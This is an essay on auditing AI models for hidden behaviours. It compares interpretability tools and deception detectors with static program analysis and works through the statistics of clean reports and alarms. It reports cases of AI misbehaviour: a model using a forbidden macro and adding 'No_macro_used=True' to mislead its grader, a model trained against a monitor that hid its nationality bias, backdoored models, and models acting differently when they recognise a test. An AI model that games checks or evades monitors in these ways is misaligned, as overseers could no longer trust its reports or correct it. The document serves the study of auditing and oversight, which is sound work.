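In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its written reasoning. Each prompt's label is whether § appears in the final answer.

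How often the model printed the symbol depended on what the researchers told it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it printed the symbol in 5 percent of answers by default, 94 percent when told it was being evaluated, and none when told it wasn't.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They scored each tool by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt with the symbol above a random prompt without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Across four benchmarks, the best version of each kind of tool had a median score of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words) and 0.63 for activation oracles. On one benchmark, none of the three did clearly better than chance.

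The experiment didn't test NLAs. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because its appearance depends mostly on whether a request is formatted like an exam question and very little on signs that the request is a safety test. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about any tool whose makers have shown only that its readings move in the right direction.

### Leading questions

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, and the question's wording can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether ethical concern was the reason. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks,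 one invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

A question can suggest a false answer to the oracle, much as steering towards honesty led AuditBench targets to report faults they didn't have. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected topic in its output is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's "yes".

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists vagueness as another common fault and points out that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. In text inversion, the tool roughly reconstructs the target model's input text and answers from that. Its answer may be correct but tell the auditor only what they could have learned by reading the text.

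Models that hint at a secret word but never write it provide a way round this problem, because a tool can't copy the word from their answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve such models, like those described earlier. NLAs made for the original models, with no further training, named the word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. But this result is for a planted secret, and the NLAs still left the word out at most positions.

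### Finding meaning in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" spots in its brain because it tested a great many spots separately, and some passed by chance. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the study's message was that researchers who run many tests must correct for the number of tests, though people often cite it as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. An auditor who flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations looks suspicious must make a similar correction.

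*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence of a comparable problem with neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights were random, and which had therefore learned nothing. The paper proposes running the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If T is the method's score on the real network and B is the number of copies, the test computes

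p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the real one.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still preserves information about which words are in the review, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews. The probes' success therefore didn't show that BERT had computed the reviewer's opinion. On a different task, identifying parts of speech, probes on BERT's middle layers did outperform those on the random copies.

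For instance, auditors could use this test to check whether a deception probe detects something the model has learned or only words associated with lying. It wouldn't settle whether the model uses that information.

### How can anyone confirm an alarm?

When a static analyser reports that the bill-splitting function may divide by zero, a programmer can call the function with a party of one and see that it crashes. The crash proves that the alarm is true, whatever the analyser's false-alarm rate. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove the alarm false, but the programmer still knows what would confirm it.

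Rerunning a prompt can likewise confirm an alarm about a model's behaviour, but an alarm about its reasons is harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (a kind of programming shortcut) in a task. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its program. Anyone who reads the program can see both the macro and the line. NLA explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader. That may be true, but running the program would not show whether the model had this motive.

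"True" has more than one meaning here. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Such a claim could still be wrong about how the model produces its answer. For example, the activation might contain the idea of a grader without that idea affecting the program the model writes.

For some claims about what caused a model's behaviour, the closest equivalent of a failing input is an edited prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters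 `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which is strong evidence that the original names had misled the model.

Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such experiments to evaluate white-box tools. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The causal link appeared in the NLA's output for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

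The same tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours, which can leave readable traces in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these traces stand out because they have no source in the prompt, whereas an ordinary part of the prompt often causes a natural behaviour. If so, a white-box alarm that proved reliable on planted behaviours may be less reliable on natural ones.

The experiment may underestimate the tools, because it covers only behaviours whose causes an auditor can find by editing the prompt, without a white-box tool. The tools would be most valuable for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones, where a false alarm could go unnoticed.

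## Where does the comparison with programs fail?

Better tools may solve some of the problems with confirming an alarm. Other problems come from lasting differences between AI models and programs. Most of these differences make auditing a model harder than analysing a program, but a few make it easier.

### Nobody can yet write down "not deceptive"

A programming language's definition specifies what counts as division by zero, so an analyser can look for it in any program written in that language. Deception has no such definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Identifying it requires knowing what the model believes and wants. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, whereas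 a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and it is often unclear which one a model resembles.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and a second copy of the model, which read the summaries and made the decisions, responded to that language. The first copy may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have learned a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues don't know whether a deception detector should flag this case, so they couldn't use it to test one.

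Some researchers look instead for lying, where a model states something it believes to be false. Looking for lies could miss the loan model, because its summaries needn't contain a false statement. It also still depends on the model's beliefs, which a prompt can sometimes change. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true.

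Auditors can also measure something a judge can recognise in a transcript. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) counted as deception any significant claim that contradicted a stated set of facts or went beyond what they supported. This definition leaves out intention, so it can include honest mistakes. Judges also applied it very differently. Three AI models each held 120 conversations with a simulated user, and the same three models judged all the transcripts. The table shows the percentage of conversations each judge passed.

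| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge, and Opus ranked first under the other two judges. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges passed almost the same share of GPT-5.5's conversations, but both flagged only 10 of the 36 that at least one flagged. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual slips. Two static analysers can also disagree about a program, but if one correctly reports that the program can crash, some input will make it crash. No experiment can show which judge is right about deception until someone decides what counts as deception.

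A stand-in may even measure the wrong thing. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a game in which a model could stop and declare that it had finished. Every such declaration was false, because the game ended automatically when a player really finished. But the model wasn't told the criterion for finishing, so a false declaration could have been an honest mistake. The paper recommends repeating such tests with the criterion disclosed. If the false declarations then disappear, the original test was measuring ignorance of the criterion, not dishonesty.

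Program verification also has a specification problem. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, which may not capture what the author wanted. Their tool has one AI model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another model compare the translation with that requirement. This check requires a formal specification. Most of the missed bugs that Habib and Pradel examined were specific to one application, and no general rule described them. No general rule describes deception either, so it resembles the faults that static analysers handle worst. Violations of narrow rules such as "never output this password" are more like the faults they handle well.

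### What do the parts of a network mean?

A static analyser also relies on knowing what each statement does. The instruction `x = x + 1` has one defined effect, and the analyser's update rule follows from it. The arithmetic in a neural network is just as exact, which is why network verifiers work. But nobody has defined what a neuron or group of neurons represents, and an auditor who reports a concealed motive is making a claim about what the model's neurons represent.

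Several explanations can fit the same network equally well, a problem that researchers call non-identifiability, after a term from statistics. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated it on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, for instance:

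- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers tested whether each circuit in the network could compute XOR on its own, and 85 did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step. On average, about 536 readings per circuit were consistent with the neurons' activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they altered those steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

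Larger networks had even more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so a language model, which has many tasks, might be less ambiguous than these toy networks. Nobody can check this by listing every explanation of a large model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

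They also discuss whether this matters, since an explanation that correctly predicts and controls a model may be useful even if others would work equally well. It matters to an auditor because two explanations can agree on every tested input and disagree on the untested ones, where a hidden behaviour would be. The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues rule out explanations that don't match a model's internal steps, but more than one explanation could satisfy them.

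Two papers from 2026 therefore recommend that researchers state the assumptions behind their explanations, as Astrée's users had to. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal claims. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. If the output changes, the researcher may conclude that the patched part of the model normally produces the behaviour. This assumes that the copied activations didn't trigger another, usually dormant pathway, and Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such patching can mislead. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

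None of the ten papers they searched had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for a sample of 30 papers, but this is weaker evidence because the people who classified those papers saw only the abstracts and basic details.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the confusion that can result. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that each explanation was partly right, and that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a system that records which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each finding depends on. Readers of an audit would then know which findings to withdraw if an assumption failed.

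### Are neurons readable after all?

The parts of a network may have clearer meanings than researchers used to think. In *decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic took the older view that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, but the features they find depend partly on which autoencoder they use. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one for the same model.

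The evidence for neurons has grown quickly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable. The two estimates used different models and methods, so the difference isn't all due to better understanding.

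Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge used these descriptions to predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's "expert" layers, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent.

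These tests are lenient for an auditor's purposes. The judge had to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from near misses. A small average rise in error could also hide a large change in some rare behaviour. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. To stay within the same 2.9 percent, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the methods work on the companies' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

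If neurons are as readable as this work suggests, auditors will have a natural set of parts to examine and won't need to choose between competing dictionaries of features. Auditors could still disagree about how the neurons work together. Méloux and colleagues also interpreted individual neurons and found thousands of competing explanations for a network with only six hidden neurons.

### Bugs and tendencies

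The original bill-splitting function crashes every time the host dines alone, but a language model can respond differently to the same input. It usually picks each word at random according to a list of probabilities, and almost every word has some chance of being picked. Almost any model could therefore write a particular harmful sentence, so an alarm that reports only the possibility, as a static analyser's does, would be true but useless. The auditor has to ask how often the model writes the sentence, and in what circumstances.

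A model's pass rate can depend heavily on the circumstances of the test. With GPT-5.5 as both the tested model and the judge, Fogliato and colleagues measured a pass rate of 77 percent when the simulated user stated something false and 87 percent in conversations that tested accountability. Using a different model to play the user raised the overall rate from 82 percent to above 90. Simply repeating the conversations gave rates between 82 and 87 percent, so the researchers treat differences of that size as noise.

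Some program faults are intermittent too, such as data races, which depend on timing, but a developer can remove a race completely by adding a lock. Developers have no comparable way to remove a model's tendency to flatter, so a specification for a model has to state an acceptable rate and the kind of use it covers, for example fewer than one flattering answer in 1,000 customer-service conversations. Random sampling can test whether a model meets such a specification, but the result holds only for conversations like those sampled.

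### Repairs that undo the audit

A programmer can repair the bill-splitting function by changing one line, and the analyser can recheck it immediately. Even in code, a repair can affect distant parts of the program, and Airbus's engineers warned that a small change could bring back many false alarms. But the programmer can see exactly which lines changed and trace what depends on them.

Retraining may alter every weight in a model, so a clean report from an earlier audit applies only to the old version, even if the developers retrained the model just to fix the one fault the auditors found. Retraining can also add faults, as when a data error taught some AuditBench models to write the user's replies.

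The audit tools may need retraining as well. Arora and colleagues note that learned features are hard to use throughout a model's training without extra computation. A tool can sometimes still work after a modest change to the model. For example, NLAs made for the original models identified secret words that researchers had trained into new versions. Auditors would still have to check that the tool works on the new model.

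Developers might instead try to edit out the fault. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. No single edit worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. Steering worked better when they derived it from the backdoor's trigger, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to written answers, so a developer who relied on such tests might think a harmful repair was safe.

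### Models that learn to pass

A programmer may rewrite a line merely to silence an analyser's warning, but has to decide to do so. Training can have the same effect on a model without anybody deciding on it. In the loan experiment, training against a monitor that penalised explicit mentions of nationality removed the mentions but kept the discrimination. If developers train a model against an audit tool, the model may likewise stop doing whatever the tool detects while the fault continues in another form. The tool's detection rate on earlier test models would then be a poor guide to its performance on this model.

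Malware analysis is a closer comparison here than bug-finding. Malware writers can test their software against common virus scanners and keep changing it until none of them flags it. Some malware checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if it is, much as a model might behave better when it recognises a safety test. Malware analysts therefore don't treat a clean scan as proof that a file is safe. They constantly update their scanners and limit what unfamiliar programs can do. AI developers could similarly keep some audit tools out of training and use them only for a final check.

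Malware authors try to fool scanners, while a model may learn to evade a detector only because training happened to reward evasion. AI developers also control training, so they can choose not to train against a detector, whereas malware analysts have no such control over malware authors.

### Where models are easier to examine

Anthropic points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. An auditor can also save a model's internal state partway through an answer and restart from that point a hundred times to see how often the model goes on to cheat. A program that depends on files, clocks and other computers is much harder to return to an earlier state. An AI agent that sends emails or changes files has the same problem.

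Editing a model's activations can test what causes its behaviour. For example, when Llama 3.1 names the capital of the state that contains a given city, it first identifies the state. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represent this intermediate step, and editing their activations changed the model's answer.

Such edits can also distinguish between features with similar descriptions. Researchers writing in 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of such features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output on a particular prompt when the researchers steered against it. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue, so an auditor who read only the descriptions could easily have picked the wrong one. These edits still depend on assumptions like those Lin and Liu describe.

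Comparing a model with an earlier version also takes little work, because retraining usually keeps the network's layout. Shone and Dunlap compared versions neuron by neuron and found that retraining reuses functions that neurons already had, which should make the changes easier to describe. Auditors of a retrained model can therefore start with what changed, as Infer does with new code. But they also have to check more than the changes, because a small change in the weights may affect behaviour on inputs unrelated to the repair.

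### Which lessons carry over?

The evidence about false alarms still applies despite all these differences, because it concerns the people who read the reports. The hardness results for neural networks also still hold, since they don't depend on a comparison with programs. Auditors who issue a clean report must still state which class of fault it covers and what they assumed. For a model, they must also state which version they examined, what kind of use they had in mind, and what rate of the behaviour they would accept.

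Detection rates carry over less well from programs to models, because a rate may stop applying once developers train a model against the tool. Developers can fix a fault in a model and rerun the analysis, as programmers do, but the new audit has to cover the whole model. Rerunning a prompt can still confirm an alarm about behaviour, though measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes many runs.

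Astrée's success is the hardest to repeat because it depended on having a list of errors to rule out and a fixed meaning for every program statement. An auditor trying to prove that a model is not deceptive would have neither.

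## What should one believe after a clean report or an alarm?

How much an audit should change a safety team's beliefs depends on the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour (the prior), the audit's detection rate, and its false-alarm rate on harmless models. With the illustrative values below, a clean report roughly halves the chance of a hidden behaviour, and an alarm is about as likely to be false as true.

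### The arithmetic for 1,000 models

Suppose a team audits 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden behaviour, so the prior is 10 percent. The audit detects the behaviour in half of these models and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other 900.

| | Alarm | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

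Of the 905 models with a clean report, 50 have a hidden behaviour, or 5.5 percent. Of the 95 models with an alarm, 50 have one, or 53 percent. In general, with prior π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

P(hidden behaviour | clean report) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

P(hidden behaviour | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

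| Prior | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after a clean report | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 22% | 5% | 8.4% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 6.5% | 22% |

If hidden behaviours are rare, most alarms are false, even though the audit's error rates are the same as when they are common. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes alarms much more reliable but barely changes how far a clean report can be trusted. A team that wants to rely on clean reports therefore needs a higher detection rate. At a detection rate of 22 percent, a clean report is almost no evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

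### Where would the three numbers come from?

All these inputs are illustrative. The detection rates of 22 and 50 percent are close to the lowest and highest averages for AuditBench's four kinds of target, but those averages are for planted behaviours. Nobody has measured the detection rate for behaviours that arise on their own.

AuditBench didn't measure a false-alarm rate, and the two auditing games included only five harmless models in total. The NLA test's 4 percent noise floor was for single transcripts, so it isn't a false-alarm rate for a whole audit.

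Nobody has measured the prior either. A developer could try to estimate it from its track record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. Someone who starts with no opinion about the method should expect the next use to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

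If a developer's last eight models had no hidden behaviour, the formula gives a probability of 9/10 that the next one has none, so the prior for hidden behaviour is 10 percent. But the formula assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. The developer also has to know that the eight models had no hidden behaviour, and it may know only that nobody found any.

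A high detection rate is no use without a low false-alarm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test that provokes harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, so its result is no evidence of whether a model is safe. The AuditBench agent, which had to name up to ten possible behaviours, might be almost as uninformative if a safety team treated every list it produced as an alarm.

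### Sixteen clean runs

Repeating the audit would make a miss much less likely if the runs were independent. If each run had a 50 percent chance of finding a behaviour, the chance of sixteen runs all missing it would be 1 in 65,536. Sixteen clean reports would lower a 10 percent prior probability that the model has the behaviour to about 1 in 260,000. But false alarms would become more common, and 56 percent of harmless models would get at least one.

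But the misses aren't independent, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others, as Sheshadri and colleagues found.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 models with a hidden behaviour have one that is easy to detect, which each run finds 95 percent of the time, and the other 50 have one that is hard to detect, which each run finds 5 percent of the time. The average detection rate is still 50 percent. Almost none of the models with easy behaviours would get sixteen clean reports, but about 22 of the models with hard behaviours would, and so would about 396 of the 900 harmless ones. A model with sixteen clean reports would therefore have a 22 in 418 chance of a hidden behaviour, or 5.3 percent, which is barely lower than the 5.5 percent after one clean report.

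The other fifteen runs achieve almost nothing because the audit flags models with hard behaviours no more often than harmless models. A team can check for this problem by looking at the detection rate for each planted behaviour separately, since the average hides it.

### Programs that failed together

Using several different auditors may be better than repeating one. In a similar approach to software, called N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

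Students at two universities wrote the versions without discussing the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst passed 99 percent of the tests.

Two or more of the 27 versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

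Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so using programmers from different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes.

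Versions of a program can fail on the same input even without a common mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, when one auditor misses a behaviour, the behaviour is probably hard to find, so the next auditor's chance of finding it is below average.

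Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising their result, which came from one small program. They found that extra versions help less than the theory predicts, but such versions may still help. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that extra versions can be worthwhile even when their failures aren't independent.

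### Auditors with the same blind spots

AI models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

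Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli measured how much independent information the panel provided with a standard formula. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth

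k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2.

Choosing auditors from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore add more to a group of auditors than another strong one, if it can do the job at all.

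These experiments tested judges, so they don't show how strongly auditors' misses are correlated, but they suggest how much correlation could matter. With the original 10 percent prior, two clean reports from independent auditors would leave a 3.0 percent chance of a hidden behaviour. The chance would be about 4.6 percent if the auditors' misses had a correlation of 0.56, and it would stay at 5.5 percent if the second auditor always agreed with the first.

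An auditing agent from the same family as the target model could also treat a behaviour as normal because it behaves the same way. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. AuditBench's detection rates don't include this effect, since its agent was a Claude model and its main targets were Llama models. A company that audits its newest model with an earlier version should measure the detection rate for that pair of models.

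### What 3,000 clean conversations establish

A team can also estimate how often a model misbehaves, without finding out why. If the model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if the team sees no misbehavior in 3,000 conversations, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

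Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there never would be any. It depends on several conditions:

- The conversations are independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 prompts may be worth little more than 30 trials.
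- They are a random sample of the conversations people will have with the model.
- The judge recognises every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in use, which may be untrue if it recognises the test.

Even when the conditions hold, a low rate doesn't mean that a hidden behaviour is absent. One AuditBench model gives only praise to Anthropic's researchers. Suppose these researchers take part in one of every 100,000 of its conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have a 97 percent chance of including none of theirs. The model's overall rate of misbehaviour would be below 1 in 1,000, even though it flattered every Anthropic researcher who used it. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would also allow 1,000 failures a day in a model that holds a million conversations daily.

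Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research arm, calculates how much a clean test, one with no failures, should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 clean prompts halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of the 520 prompts in the safety benchmark AdvBench reduces the odds by only 23 percent. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds.

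Even a single failure in such a test can be evidence for the lower failure rate. At a rate of 1 in 100, AdvBench's 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so getting only one is more likely under the lower rate.

These calculations are also a reason to develop auditing agents. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, as in Kaur's figures, one clean result cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. Random testing for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. Kaur's figures are invented, however, and detection rates on AuditBench are well below 90 percent.

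### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Some failures would be unacceptable at rates far below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini studied an aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer has no prior opinion about that rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

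t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, an observer can therefore expect only even odds of another thousand, and a 1 in 11 chance of another ten thousand. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion, or about 114,000 years of operation.

Removing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Retraining a language model would also require a new run.

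Someone who already has strong grounds for confidence in a program needs less testing, but their confidence then rests mostly on those grounds. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but it is tested for only a thousand. To conclude that the program meets the requirement, an observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining tests with proofs, a good development record and several versions of the program, and concluded that this would help only slightly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no practical experiment can confirm that separate versions fail independently at such low rates.

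AI developers can test much faster than aircraft makers could in 1993, by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit for all software, and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit then comes from doubts about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. For a language model, a billion simulated conversations would be of little use if the judge couldn't recognise deception or the simulated users never triggered it.

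### Estimating what remains

Software engineers have two methods for estimating how many faults a search has missed. One is fault seeding, in which they plant faults in a program and count how many the testers find. Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75 percent, along with 30 real ones. If they also found 75 percent of the real faults, there were 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total, and 10 have not been found.

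The estimate is accurate only if real and planted faults are equally easy to find. If the real ones were half as easy to find, the testers found 37.5 percent of them, so there were 80 in total and 50 remain. In a model, planted and natural behaviours may well differ in how easy they are to find.

A safety team could get a more relevant detection rate than AuditBench's by planting behaviours in copies of its own model and having the agent audit them. But if the audit of the real model finds nothing, the seeding formula gives 0 / 0.75 = 0 remaining behaviours, and it would give the same result even if the agent had found only one planted behaviour in 20. The team should instead use Bayes' theorem to combine the detection rate with a prior.

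Capture-recapture needs no planted faults. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. Suppose two auditors examine the same group of models. One finds 12 hidden behaviours, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's 12, so its 10 findings are probably about half the total, which gives

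12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the auditors found 16 different behaviours, so about 4 remain.

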